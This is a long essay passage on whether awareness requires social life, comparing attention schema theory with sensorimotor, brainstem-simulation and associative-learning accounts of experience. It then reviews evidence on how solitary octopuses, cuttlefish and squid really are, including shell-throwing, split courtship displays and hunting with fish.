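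In 2017, Graziano and Webb argued that any nervous system able to control attention should have at least a simple model of that attention. They concluded that almost every animal with a nervous system should have some form of attention schema. Their argument doesn't support a conclusion this broad, because they count the competition among neurons in a crab's eye as a simple kind of attention. Nothing needs to control that competition, so their argument gives no reason to expect a model of it.

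They tentatively attribute a simple form of conscious experience to mammals, birds and reptiles, but not to frogs and fish. A frog's tectum would need a model of how the animal's eyes, head and body turn towards things, but they think such a model contains nothing that people would recognise as experience, and they call it a precursor. Only the richer model that goes with the cortex, or with the corresponding forebrain structure in birds and reptiles, would describe something like a mind taking hold of an object.

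The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that only humans need an attention schema and that dogs do not. Graziano replied in 2020 that without one, an animal's attention would be captured by every new stimulus. He thinks humans add a layer of beliefs and myths about the mind to a model that they share with many other animals.

This view traces awareness through the evolution of the vertebrate brain, so it does not readily extend to octopuses. In the 2019 book extract on Literary Hub, Graziano gives reasons to expect octopuses to have well-developed attention. They hunt by sight, which brings in more information than any other sense, and a predator has to pick out what is useful quickly. He thinks they probably also have models of their own bodies, perhaps a separate one for each arm. But he does not infer that they have a model of attention, and he says that biologists have studied the mechanisms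 of attention much less thoroughly in invertebrates than in vertebrates. In 2022 Graziano wrote that a mechanism like the vertebrate one may have evolved independently in octopuses, but that "the evidence is not yet clear".

That caution is hard to reconcile with Graziano's 2020 rule. If every creature that directs its attention must have an attention schema, an octopus that chooses which crab to stalk should have one, whatever its brain looks like. Either Graziano doubts that octopuses control their attention in the relevant sense, or he does not rely on the rule alone. The second position would be reasonable, given how little the theorems prove.

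The order of the last two steps matters most for solitary animals, since they are natural candidates for modeling their own attention and nobody else's. But a solitary animal could still take the last step and model the attention of others. Graziano and Webb observe that a zebra would benefit from registering whether a lion is aware of it. An octopus also has predators, so it might benefit in the same way.

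### When people attend without being aware

If awareness is the model the brain uses to control attention, then people should be able to attend to something they are unaware of, but they should control that attention badly, as they would a numb arm. Psychologists can test this with faint or very brief stimuli, which often draw attention without being noticed.

In an experiment that P. A. McCormick published in 1997, a cue appeared on one side of a screen, and participants knew that the target would usually appear on the opposite side. When they saw the cue, they identified targets opposite it more quickly, so they had moved their attention as the task required. When they did not see the cue, they were quicker to identify targets at its location, because it had captured their attention and they failed to move it away.

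In a 2006 study by Yoshiaki Tsushima and colleagues, participants had to pick out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while dots moved in the background. They did fairly well when none of the dots moved together. When 5 per cent moved together, too few for people to tell the direction, performance dropped sharply. At 20 per cent, the motion was easy to see and no longer did any measurable harm. When the researchers lowered the dots' contrast, more dots had to move together for the motion to be visible, and the percentage that most impaired performance also rose.

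Graziano and Webb describe an experiment from their own laboratory on the stability of attention over time. A dot flashed on one side of the screen, followed by a ring on each side. Participants did not see the dot if the rings came 50 milliseconds after it, but they did see it if the rings came after 100 milliseconds. The researchers measured how much attention the dot had drawn by comparing reaction times to a later target on the same side or the opposite side. Attention to a seen dot declined gradually, while attention to an unseen dot rose to a peak and then fell. Attention to the unseen dot was stronger than attention to the seen dot after 270 milliseconds, but weaker by 590 milliseconds.

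Graziano (2022) concludes that without awareness of a thing, control of attention to it "almost entirely breaks down", and that consciousness is necessary for this control. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reviews much of the same evidence more cautiously. People who saw McCormick's cue may have had better information about where it was, and that alone could have helped them to look the other way. The same doubt applies to the dot experiment, because the rings came later when participants saw the dot. Thorat and Chopra give most weight to Tsushima's result. In that experiment the weaker signal disrupted performance more, which rules out the explanation that people respond more to whatever they have more information about. But even this result is an association, because a stronger signal might separately cause both awareness of the motion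 and the effort to suppress it.

Awareness is also associated with abilities other than controlling attention. Thorat and Chopra describe a study of GY, a man with extensive damage to his left visual cortex, who could make correct judgements about patterns on his right while reporting that he hardly ever saw them. The researchers adjusted the contrast until he was about equally accurate on both sides, with 76 per cent correct in his normal field and 79 per cent in the blind one. He was about equally willing to bet on his answers in each field, but his bets correlated more strongly with whether he was right in the normal field (0.52) than in the blind field (0.30). So awareness seems to help people judge their own accuracy. An attention schema might explain this too, or the brain may have a separate model of how reliable its perceptions are.

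### From a useful model to awareness

Engineers put a model of a robot arm into the system that guides it, and nobody supposes that this makes the system aware of the arm. Thorat and Chopra, though sympathetic to theories like Graziano's, ask why a model of attention should be different. Their objection does not depend on belief in a non-physical mind, because their working hypothesis is functionalism, the view that a system with the right organisation has the corresponding conscious states, whatever it is made of.

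This view involves two separate inferences. The first is that brains contain a model of attention because it helps them control attention. The second is that this model supplies the information people use when they judge that they are aware. Evidence for the first, including all the evidence about control, does not support the second. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) makes the same point about the tests on artificial networks, which support the claim about control but do not measure anything subjective.

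The gap also exists within the theory. Graziano and Webb describe a frog that has a useful model of attention, but they deny that it has conscious experience because the model contains the wrong information. Being useful for control is therefore not enough to make a model produce conscious experience, and the theory has to specify what information the model must contain.

Graziano answers that a cortical attention schema leaves out all physical detail, so a brain consulting it finds only a vague inner grasp of things. Thorat and Chopra, following the philosophers David Chalmers and François Kammerer, reply that leaving out detail does not explain why experience persistently seems impossible to reduce to brain processes. The body schema leaves out tendons and bones, yet people do not conclude that their arms are non-physical. Graziano could answer that people can also see and touch their arms,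 but not their attention. The theory also has yet to explain what distinguishes an injury that hurts from one that an animal merely detects and avoids.

In his 2022 paper, Graziano bases his reply on two principles. The first, which underlies his apple example, is that any information that comes out of a brain must have been in it. A man who hallucinates an apple and insists it is there has information about an apple in his brain, but no apple in front of him. Likewise, a brain's description of itself as having experiences would make a person certain of them even if the description were inaccurate. The second principle is that the brain's models are never accurate. The visual system represents white as brightness without colour, although white light is a mixture of colours. Physicists do not have to explain how the colour is removed, because it never is. Graziano argues that scientists similarly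 do not have to find a non-physical feeling that matches the brain's description of one.

Graziano thinks that something real, attention, lies behind awareness, so he does not conclude that awareness is a mere illusion. He compares the attention schema to a police sketch, which depicts a real suspect even though the suspect is not flat or made of graphite. *The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness* (Graziano, 2018) ends its explanation with a machine that claims to be aware and whose computations keep leading it back to that claim. Graziano considers how a machine comes to do this an engineering problem, so he sees no gap left in the explanation.

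The two principles are plausible, but they would apply equally to a simplified model of any process in the brain, not just attention, and Graziano treats the identity of that process as a separate question. He argues that it is attention because awareness follows attention more closely than it follows memory, emotion or decision-making, and because a description of attention without its physical details sounds much like a description of awareness. These are reasons to take the second inference seriously, and further experiments could strengthen them. But they concern what people believe and say about their experience, so they will not persuade anyone who thinks that a pain is more than the brain's description of it.

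An octopus makes no claims about its experience, so researchers can test only whether it controls its attention as an aware person does. They could adapt McCormick's task by teaching an octopus that food appears on the side opposite a flash, then making the flash fainter. If the octopus moved away from bright flashes but towards faint ones, it would match McCormick's participants. That would be some evidence of a control model, but it would not reveal whether the model represents the octopus as having the flash in mind, or whether the octopus feels anything when it sees one.

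## Views on which experience needs neither other minds nor a model of attention

Graziano explains awareness by what a brain represents about itself. Other philosophers and biologists trace felt experience to things animals do, such as moving around, learning and weighing one need against another. Solitary animals do all of these. If the second group is right, an octopus attacking a hermit crab could feel the sting of an anemone on the crab's shell without representing itself as feeling it, and without any notion that other animals have feelings.

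### Sensing and acting

Whenever an animal moves, it changes what it senses. Biologists call such changes reafference. A crawling animal that feels pressure on its skin may have bumped into a rock or been found by a predator, and the two cases call for different responses.

Many nervous systems deal with this problem using an efference copy. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, describes this as a duplicate of the movement command. The duplicate goes to the sensory structures, which can then discount the changes the movement should cause. The scene stays still when the eye muscles turn the eye, but seems to jump when a finger pressing lightly on the side of the eye moves it just as far, because the brain issued no command to copy.

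Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, argue that reafference is older than this mechanism. Their survey begins with sponges and comb jellies, and covers the changes animals cause by moving around and by altering their shape, both of which an octopus does a great deal. They also think reafference was important in the evolution of the "body-self", an organisation that lets an animal sense and act as a single unit.

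Having a body-self is different from having a model of oneself. A speakerphone keeps a copy of the signal going to its loudspeaker and subtracts the expected echo from what its microphone picks up. This separates its own sound from other sounds in the room, although the speakerphone doesn't represent itself as the source. An efference copy carries information about the animal's own movement, so it could generously be called a very small self-model. But it doesn't represent the animal as seeing or wanting anything, and it need not include a lasting description of the body.

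Godfrey-Smith bases his account of felt experience on the link between sensing and action. In his view, muscle allowed animals such as jellyfish to act on a scale that sponges could not, and sensing evolved together with action in order to guide it. He argues that an animal that senses in order to act has a point of view, because things seem a certain way to it and it responds to them. He rejects the idea that actions serve to make sensation predictable. The male funnel-web spider, for example, spends almost all its life in a den, and it could avoid surprises by never leaving, but then it would never mate (Godfrey-Smith, 2026).

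Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, argues that complex traits do not appear all at once, so felt experience must have arisen gradually if it is part of the material world. He holds what he calls the transformation view, that simple feelings such as pain and thirst came early and complex cognition later transformed them. Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, defends the rival "latecomer view", that there was no experience before complex cognition. Gradualism is hard to reconcile with any theory, social or not, that traces experience to a single evolutionary episode, because there may have been no first feeling to explain.

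On Godfrey-Smith's account, a solitary animal that moves, senses and deals with the results should have some felt experience. He points out that octopuses can identify objects despite changes in how the objects look. An animal needs this ability if its own movements keep changing its view.

Skilled action without feeling would count against Godfrey-Smith's account, and blindsight seems to be an example. *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the condition to injury of the primary visual cortex. Blindsight let the patient GY judge patterns he hardly ever saw, so using the senses to guide a response is not enough for an experience of the thing sensed. Godfrey-Smith could answer that his account concerns whole animals, and that blindsight affects one stream of information in a person who otherwise has experiences. A whole animal that coped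 normally with its surroundings and felt nothing would be a better counterexample, but nobody knows how to recognise one.

### One picture of targets, body and needs

In *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that consciousness, by which he means felt experience, arose to help mobile animals with centralised brains make decisions. He bases this on the observation that people experience a stable world but not the calculations that keep it stable. For example, a room does not appear to spin when they move their eyes, head or body.

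Merker (2007) argues in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* that an animal must rank its needs, choose a target and choose a movement, and that the best answer to each depends on the others. He calls this three-way dependence the "selection triangle". Suppose a hungry octopus has a small crab within reach and a large one behind it. The better target depends on how hungry the octopus is, which way it is facing and how much energy it has left. A brain would choose better by making the three decisions together than by making them separately.

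It is difficult for a brain to combine the place of a crab on the retina, the bend of a limb and the strength of hunger, because they have no common unit and every movement disturbs the senses. Merker proposes that the vertebrate brain solves this problem with a simulation, in which a model body moves within a model world and needs influence what that body does. In his view, conscious creatures experience the simulation from a point inside the model body's head.

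Merker's theory therefore requires a self-model, but of the body rather than of attention. Merker (2013) adds in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* that a first-person point of view implies neither self-consciousness nor a self-image. An animal can see the world from a particular position without any idea of itself as the viewer.

Merker places the simulation in the upper brainstem, which all vertebrates have, rather than in the cerebral cortex. Part of his evidence comes from 750 epilepsy operations reported by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper. They removed large pieces of cortex from patients under local anaesthetic, and the patients stayed conscious throughout. Merker also cites an experiment on cats by James Sprague. Removing the visual areas of the cortex on one side made a cat unresponsive to anything in view on the opposite side. When Sprague then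 damaged part of the midbrain as well, the cat could again turn towards moving objects on that side. The first operation had evidently disabled a midbrain mechanism that could still guide the animal.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Penfield and Jasper's patients still had much of their cortex, and Sprague's cats did not recover the ability to tell visual patterns apart. Hill (2016), in *Insects*, objects that the midbrain supports much more primitive behaviour than the kind that seems to depend on consciousness. A cat that turns towards a moving object may have no visual experience of it.

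Merker designed his theory for vertebrates, and in 2007 he contrasted their centralised brains with the nervous systems of insects. An ant's body can survive without its brain and still perform many complex actions if suitably stimulated. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein later argued that a structure in the insect brain does a similar job to the vertebrate midbrain. In *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), Merker welcomed their work as a correction to the impression that insects lack central integration.

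The same issue arises for octopuses, which have most of their neurons in their arms. *Cephalopod Behavior* (2022) cites the philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante, who suggests that an octopus's experience may not form a unified whole. However, octopuses can learn to use sight to guide an arm to food in a transparent maze, so the arms do not act entirely on their own.

A solitary animal needs to combine information about targets, its body and its needs as much as a social one does. Merker's list of behaviours that the vertebrate hypothalamus regulates includes social and parental behaviour, but also exploring, feeding, defence, aggression and sex. An animal with no interest in company still has other motives that compete. An animal would count against Merker's view if it showed strong signs of feeling but its nervous system never combined the three kinds of information. An octopus whose arms chose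 their own targets, without regard to the needs of the whole animal, might be such a case.

### Open-ended learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for evidence of experience in how animals learn. Their method comes from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life. Scientists largely agree on a list of capacities that together are enough for life, including metabolism, growth and reproduction, even though they disagree about what life is. Gánti looked for one capacity that could not have arisen without all the others. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to produce lineages that vary in an open-ended way.

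Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give a similar list for felt experience. Their eight capacities are:

- making information available throughout the brain
- binding features into objects
- selective attention
- representing the world and the body
- integrating information over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
- acting through a body
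- registering the difference between self and other

They hold that a living animal with all eight features on their list has experiences, but they don't say that any one feature is necessary. The list includes attention but not a model of attention. To meet the last item, an animal only has to distinguish the effects of its own actions from events in the world.

The single capacity that they think requires all eight is unlimited associative learning, which has five features.

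| Feature | What the animal can do |
|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Learn about a combination of features, such as a striped object that buzzes and has a certain smell |
| Novel stimuli | Learn about something it has never met and has no reflex for |
| Second-order conditioning | After learning that one thing signals food, learn that another thing signals the first |
| Trace conditioning | Connect a signal with an outcome that follows after the signal has ended |
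| Flexible values | Quickly change its response when something good becomes bad, or the reverse |

For example, an animal must bind stripes and buzzing together to recognise a striped, buzzing object, and trace conditioning requires it to remember a signal that has gone. Birch and colleagues expect the five features to develop and evolve together. If many species had one or two without the rest, that would count against treating them as a single capacity.

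Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have all five features, as do most vertebrates and some arthropods. They do not include nautiluses. The conjecture rests on separate studies of individual features. Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment, even in rats or pigeons, that combined second-order and trace conditioning with compound stimuli. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, write more firmly that their literature survey found this kind of learning in all three groups, but they report no new test of all five features together in a cephalopod. Some results fit the proposal well. For instance, cuttlefish eat less crab when shrimp is reliably available at night, which suggests that the value they put on crab is flexible.

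Predators and prey matter in this account, but companions have no special role. Jablonka and Ginsburg date the first experiences of vertebrates and arthropods to the Cambrian, when animals that learned better were better at hunting and at escaping predators. The ancestors of octopuses and cuttlefish appeared some 250 million years later, under pressure from fish that ate them. The mimic octopus of Indonesia can imitate at least thirteen other animals, including flounders and sea snakes, mostly to deceive predators. It also imitates crabs to approach and attack them, and Jablonka and Ginsburg infer that it can recognise the pattern it copies. An animal can learn what a predator looks like without working out what the predator sees or wants, though a social theorist might still count hunting and hiding as social life.

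A solitary animal with a varied and changeable life should be able to learn in all five ways. Under the proposal, success would be evidence of experience, but failure would not be evidence that the animal feels nothing.

### Room for a social origin of self-reflection

These accounts conflict with the origin claim about felt experience, though the disagreement is fairly narrow. Andrews and Miller also place the first feelings in the Cambrian and think they served to guide behaviour. They think those feelings kept animals close to their group, whereas for Merker, or for Ginsburg and Jablonka, hunger, injury and danger would have been reason enough for feelings to evolve.

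These views distinguish self-reflection from basic experience. Merker cites an Indian "scale of sentience" that runs from "This" to "So this is I who am affected by this which is so." He counts every stage as conscious, including the first, which consists only of a sensation. He calls reflective awareness a luxury of certain big-brained species, and thinks that even they have it only intermittently. Jablonka and Ginsburg similarly hold that mindreading and empathy came later, in some birds and mammals, and that human reflection, which depends on symbols, came later still.

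The philosopher Walter Veit argues that felt experience evolved to help animals evaluate their options as their bodies and lives became more complicated. Social life adds to these complications, and he predicts that it favours the later evolution of self-awareness and mindreading.

One can therefore accept Graziano and Kastner's explanation of how people came to know and say that they are aware, while holding that their ancestors had feelings long before that. This view is a form of the expansion claim, and it gives reason to expect that an octopus can feel pain, but not that it reflects on the pain.

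### Whether the marks could occur without experience

A sceptic can grant that an octopus keeps track of its own movements, balances its needs and learns in an open-ended way, and still doubt that it feels anything. Artificial intelligence strengthens this doubt, because a program might learn in all five ways while lacking most of the eight capacities. Birch and colleagues compare such a program to a virus, which can reproduce only because living hosts exist. People designed the program, so it does not show that this kind of learning could have evolved in a world without experience. This is a fair defence of their claim about evolution, but it assumes that an animal with all eight capacities has experiences.

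Humphrey rejects that assumption. He would say that open-ended learning is a sign only of "cognitive consciousness", which he thinks octopuses have without feeling anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that such learning already requires the sense of self central to his theory, along with everything else on their list. This will not persuade someone who thinks the list leaves out feeling itself. Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge a gap between felt experience and any description of behaviour and brain activity, but say their own description comes as close as biology can.

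A better reply is to test the connection in people, who can say what they experienced. Researchers can hide an image by quickly showing another, as Graziano and Webb did with their dot and rings. Birch and colleagues predict that people will be unable to learn about the unseen image in any of the ways that make up open-ended learning, although they may still learn simpler associations. They predict the same for images shown to the blind part of the visual field in people with blindsight. Birch, reviewing Ginsburg and Jablonka's book *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, notes that people can learn a surprising amount from things they do not consciously perceive, and discusses experiments in which they learned to fear such stimuli. Simple fear learning is compatible with the proposal, but trace conditioning to an unseen image, or rapid revaluation of one, would contradict it.

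These tests depend on people's reports, which indicate both felt experience and awareness in the self-representing sense. If people can neither report an image nor use it for open-ended learning, the brain may have lost the experience of the image, its representation of itself as seeing it, or both, so Graziano could accept that result too. It would be more informative if people could learn in all five ways from images they sincerely denied seeing, because the same kind of learning in an octopus would then be much weaker evidence that it feels anything.

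## How solitary octopuses, cuttlefish and squid really are

Octopuses can count as evidence against social theories of awareness only if they live without the kind of social life those theories describe. They have a reputation for being solitary. The marine biologist David Scheel repeats a joke that when two octopuses meet, either they mate or one eats the other. But *Can We Really Be Friends with an Octopus?*, the magazine feature that quotes him, also describes a decade of reports of octopuses gathering on the sea floor, sharing dens and hunting alongside fish.

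Whether these reports challenge any theory depends on what the animals are doing. An animal tolerates its neighbours if it stays near them without fighting or fleeing. It signals if it does something, such as changing colour, whose function is to affect how others behave. Neither requires mindreading. Barnacles tolerate thousands of neighbours, and a wasp's stripes warn off birds even if the wasp knows nothing about them.

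### From avoidance to shoals

According to the Brooks Institute's editors, cephalopods are generally not very social except when they reproduce. Mating can require quick decisions, subtle colour signals and a memory for past mates. A solitary octopus also has to find a mate, and Harvard Magazine's *Let's Talk About (Octopus) Sex* (2026) reports new research in which octopuses found mates using more than sight and touch.

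Divers seldom see two adult octopuses at once, and some cuttlefish also seem to keep apart. *Natural Habitat and Wild Behaviors of the Dwarf Cuttlefish, Ascarosepion bandense* reports no direct interactions among the animals observed, but some were within a metre of each other and two had scars that looked like bites from other cuttlefish. In the laboratory, the same species shows a pattern of large black and white patches only when another cuttlefish is present. So a species that appears solitary in the field may still signal to others of its kind.

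Some squid, at the other extreme, hunt and breed in shoals. A shoal requires tolerance, but a squid could keep its place by reacting to its neighbours' movements, without telling them apart. Octopuses vary too. Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and the diver Matthew Lawrence have collected reports of social behaviour in more than a dozen octopus species, ranging from tolerance to dominance hierarchies. Labelling a whole species "solitary" or "gregarious" is therefore imprecise, which matters for comparisons of sociality with brain size such as the one Cockerill (2026) describes in *Octopus Brains Defy a Long-Held Rule About Why Animals Evolve Intelligence*.

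### Octopuses at close quarters

In 2009, Lawrence found at least eight gloomy octopuses (*Octopus tetricus*) living among discarded scallop shells while diving in Jervis Bay, in south-eastern Australia. The site became known as Octopolis, and a second one a few hundred metres away as Octlantis. Around a dozen octopuses live at each. Food is plentiful there, but suitable shelter is scarce nearby, and later arrivals can dig dens in the shells that other octopuses have thrown away. The octopuses may have gathered for the shelter rather than for each other's company.

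Octopuses interact often once they are together. *In the line of fire* (Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 21 hours of video from cameras left on the sea floor in January 2015. Roughly ten octopuses interacted 1,543 times, by fighting, mating or reaching towards a neighbour that then reacted. They also threw shells, silt and algae. To throw, an octopus gathers the material in its arms, brings its siphon (the tube through which it jets water) underneath, and blasts the material forward, sometimes by several body lengths.

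The researchers counted 102 throws, of which 17 hit another octopus. A hit could be an accident, so they looked for other signs of aiming. Octopuses usually release the material between their two front arms, but in 14 of the 98 throws the researchers could judge, it came out to one side. Six of those 14 hit another octopus, compared with 11 of the other 84. Octopuses also threw silt more often during interactions than when cleaning their dens. They threw harder when their skin was uniformly dark or medium in shade, and darker colours at this site tend to go with aggression. Harder throws hit more often, but they also travel farther, so their higher hit rate is weak evidence of aiming on its own.

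In one sequence from December 2016, a female octopus threw material ten times and hit the male in the next den five times. He had been trying to mate with her. He ducked four times, the first two after she had released the material and the last two while she was still preparing to throw. He may have learned to recognize when she was about to throw.

Two females made two-thirds of the 2015 throws, so much of this evidence comes from a few animals. Godfrey-Smith and colleagues never saw a victim throw anything back, and some throws during heated encounters went into empty water. An octopus that watches a neighbour while cleaning its den might also hit the neighbour by accident. The researchers reply that this would not explain the unusual arm positions or the preference for silt, which makes some deliberate aiming likely. But aiming requires only knowing where the neighbour is, and ducking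 requires only predicting what it will do. The octopuses also threw material towards a camera 12 times and hit its tripod twice, so throwing at something does not show that they think it has a mind.

The evidence of signalling is better. At Jervis Bay, dark colours and tall postures go with aggression, and pale, blotchy patterns with submission. *Octopus insularis*, a species found off Brazil, has a similar threat posture, so crowding at Jervis Bay did not create the whole repertoire. *Assessing Negative Welfare Measures for Wild Invertebrates* reports footage of a male adopting this posture in a confrontation with another male at Atol das Rocas.

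The larger Pacific striped octopus does more than tolerate others of its species. Arcadio Rodaniche, a biologist in Panama, reported decades ago that it lived in groups of up to 40, and that mating pairs shared dens and mated beak to beak. Other biologists doubted him, and he never published his full account. *Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus* (Caldwell, Ross and colleagues, 2015), which Rodaniche co-authored, confirmed much of it in 24 captive animals from a single site in Nicaragua. Four male-female pairs shared tanks. One pair sometimes shared a den, on at least four occasions for more than three days. That pair mated daily while sharing a den, and the male joined the female beak to beak to eat prey she had caught.

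This is the closest that any of these octopuses come to a bond, but the only evidence is one aquarium pair that spent most of its time in separate dens. It doesn't overturn the finding by Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues that no cephalopod forms long-term bonds. Sharing a den or a shrimp also doesn't show that either animal understood what the other wanted.

### Cuttlefish in disguise

Male mourning cuttlefish appear to deceive rivals deliberately. Brown, Garwood and Williamson (2012), in *It pays to cheat*, describe males that place themselves between a female and a rival. The male displays a courtship pattern on the side facing the female and a female's pattern on the side facing the rival, so that the rival leaves him alone.

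Brown's team first noticed the split display in an aquarium, then searched photographs of 108 groups of cuttlefish from Sydney Harbour, according to Gizmodo's *secrets of the half male half female cuttlefish*. Males used the display 39 per cent of the time when they were with one female and one rival, and the team never saw it in other kinds of group. Brown suggests in National Geographic's *cuttlefish woos female and dupes male with split personality skin* that a male with two rivals would be more likely to be caught, and that a male with two females tries to court both. Rivals sometimes see through the display, and a fight follows, according to the Royal Society's *Why it pays to cheat when courting a cuttlefish*.

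Brown and colleagues call this tactical deception, and conclude that sociality has played a key role in the evolution of cephalopod cognition. If they are right, cuttlefish are poor examples of minds that evolved without company. The split display is certainly a flexible signal, but it doesn't require the male to think about what his rival sees or believes. He could follow a rule to split the pattern when he has a female on one side and a single male on the other. It would be better evidence of mindreading if he dropped the disguise when the rival was still close by but facing away, or when something blocked the rival's view. The 39 per cent figure doesn't show whether males do this, because it is based on the number and sex of the animals in each group.

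### Hunting with fish

Some octopuses interact more with other species than with their own. The day octopus (*Octopus cyanea*) forages by reaching into crevices or spreading the web between its arms over a piece of coral, and reef fish often accompany it. Biologists used to assume that the fish followed only to catch whatever the octopus flushed out.

For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024), Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed 13 of these hunts, mostly or entirely off Eilat in Israel, and reconstructed the animals' paths in three dimensions. Each group had one octopus and between one and nine fish. When one animal moved away from another, the researchers counted a "pull" by the first if the second followed, or an "anchor" by the second if the first turned back. In 3.5 hours of hunting they found 516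 pulls and 664 anchors. Blue goatfish, a fast-moving species that actively searches for prey, did most of the pulling, and octopuses did most of the anchoring. In effect, the goatfish scouted for places to hunt, and the octopus determined whether and when the group moved.

Octopuses also punched the fish, mainly blacktip groupers, which wait in ambush and contribute little to the search. They punched less when blue goatfish were present or when the group was covering more ground.

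Hunting with fish seems to help the octopus. When hunting alone, it spread its web about 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for 4.6 seconds each time. With blue goatfish, it spread its web only 2.4 times, but for 13.8 seconds each time. The researchers could not see what an octopus caught under its web, so they set out baited and empty plastic fittings off Lizard Island in Australia. Octopuses kept their webs over the baited fittings for longer, which suggests that longer attempts mean more food. The octopuses were equally likely to cover baited and empty fittings, but when a fish had already attacked a fitting, they covered it about 95 per cent of the time.

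Sampaio and colleagues see the "hallmarks" of social competence in this. They also note that most animals with complex relationships with other species already have complex relationships with their own, but the day octopus does not. Its relationships with other species make it harder to call the octopus an animal without social dealings, though it is still solitary in the sense that it avoids its own kind.

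Joint hunting with fish does not amount to mindreading. Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2023), in *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods*, point out that simple rules of thumb could produce the behaviour described in earlier reports. An octopus might learn that food tends to be where a fish has just struck, and it can use a visible strike without any idea of what the fish has seen. It could also learn which fish are worth having around. Lrytas' *„Muša“ ne visus* (2026), a news report of a study of 101 encounters involving young octopuses, describes them slapping the species of fish that jab and strike at octopuses in disputes over territory. An octopus could learn to tell friendly species from hostile ones by being struck.

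### Two disputed experiments

In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses can learn by watching one another. They trained one group to choose a plastic ball of a particular colour for a reward, which took 17 to 22 sessions on average. A second group watched trained octopuses make this choice four times and then chose the same ball 70 to 86 per cent of the time.

Learning by watching would be a surprising skill in an animal that never meets its parents. The usual criticism is that the octopuses that watched may not have learned the task. Seeing another octopus attack a ball could have made that ball more attractive, an effect psychologists call stimulus enhancement. It is also odd that four demonstrations had the same effect as 17 or more training sessions. Even if the result is sound, it shows only that octopuses can use another's behaviour as information, because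 an observer can copy a choice without knowing why the other animal made it.

The second experiment used MDMA (ecstasy), a drug that makes people more sociable. Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen, in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus* (2018), let octopuses explore three connected chambers. One side chamber held an object and the other held a male octopus inside a perforated container. After receiving the drug, the octopuses spent longer in the chamber with the male and explored him with the undersides of their bodies. Dölen concluded that octopuses and people share some of the brain chemistry behind social behaviour. In the university's announcement, Kavli NDI's *What can octopuses & ecstasy reveal about human social behavior?*, the researchers said they hoped the work would have further uses if the findings are validated.

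Only four octopuses were in the drug trials. Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) object that there was no placebo group, so the trials can't show that the drug caused the change. Three of the four animals had already been through an earlier experiment with the same set-up. Edsinger and Dölen confirmed that they had reused data from that experiment as the baseline for the drug trials, though their paper did not mention this. These octopuses might have learned that a caged male was no threat, or their interest in him might have recovered overnight. Octopuses also explore ordinary objects with their undersides, so that kind of touching isn't specifically social.

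A properly controlled version of the experiment could at most show that the drug makes octopuses more tolerant of company. It would not show that octopuses had social ancestors, although the shared chemistry could be a relic of them. Serotonin, the signalling chemical involved, also helps to regulate feeding, movement and much else, so two lineages could have inherited it from a common ancestor that had no social life and later used it for similar purposes.

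### Whether predators and prey count as company

Schnell and colleagues know of no experimental evidence that any cephalopod can take another's perspective. But social theorists can argue that researchers have been observing octopuses with the wrong partners, because an octopus that avoids other octopuses still lives among predators and prey that may be watching it.

Graziano's theory is compatible with this reply. Graziano and Webb wrote in 2015 that a model of attention could help to predict "other people or animals", and gave the example of a tourist on safari who notices that a lion is paying close attention to her and should therefore get back in the car. She benefits from knowing this even though the lion is not her companion and they share no history. An octopus would likewise benefit from knowing that a seal has noticed it.

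Cephalopods adjust their defences to the predator they face. Schnell and colleagues report that common cuttlefish and Caribbean reef squid make themselves look larger and more threatening, but only to predators that this is likely to deter. They don't do it for highly dangerous fish or for predators that hunt by chemical cues. The mimic octopus imitates a banded sea snake only when territorial damselfish attack it. These animals might be taking account of who is watching and how well it can see. They might equally have a separate response, evolved or learned, for each kind of attacker.

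The reply can make it too easy to defend the claim that awareness requires social life. If every interaction with another animal counts as social, hardly any mobile animal is asocial, because nearly all of them eat other animals or risk being eaten. Almost no animal, including the octopus, could then be used to test the claim. It would no longer predict any difference between animals that live together and those that live alone, which is what made it interesting.

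A more demanding version, which can still be tested, says that no creature can be aware unless it tracks the attention of other animals, whatever their species. An octopus that was aware but responded only to a predator's size, smell and movement would refute this. But this version no longer requires companionship, which several social theories depend on. Frith's observers improve their judgement by comparing what they saw, which animals don't do with their predators. The feelings that Andrews and Miller describe kept animals close to their group, whereas a hunted animal needs to get away. Graziano and Kastner's theory is affected least, because Abel can model Bill's attention equally well if Bill is an enemy.

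Social theorists who argue that predation can create a need to model attention move closer to their opponents on the origins of awareness. Ginsburg and Jablonka already hold that hunting and escape in the Cambrian favoured animals that learned better. The two sides would still disagree about whether a hunted animal had to model its hunter's attention or only had to learn what hunters look like and do. Predation would also not create the need in every case, since an octopus gains little by tracking the attention of a clam.

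### How to tell attention from movement

Attention shows in behaviour, so an animal can respond very well to another's attention by reading behaviour alone. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives the example of an animal that expects someone to approach an object if her eyes are open and her body is turned towards it, without representing her as *seeing* the object. Casual observation rarely shows whether an animal represents seeing or only reads behaviour. Nancy King, who kept a two-spot octopus in her living room in Dallas, reports that it learned to find a crab when she pointed, but it may have learned only that food appears near fingertips.

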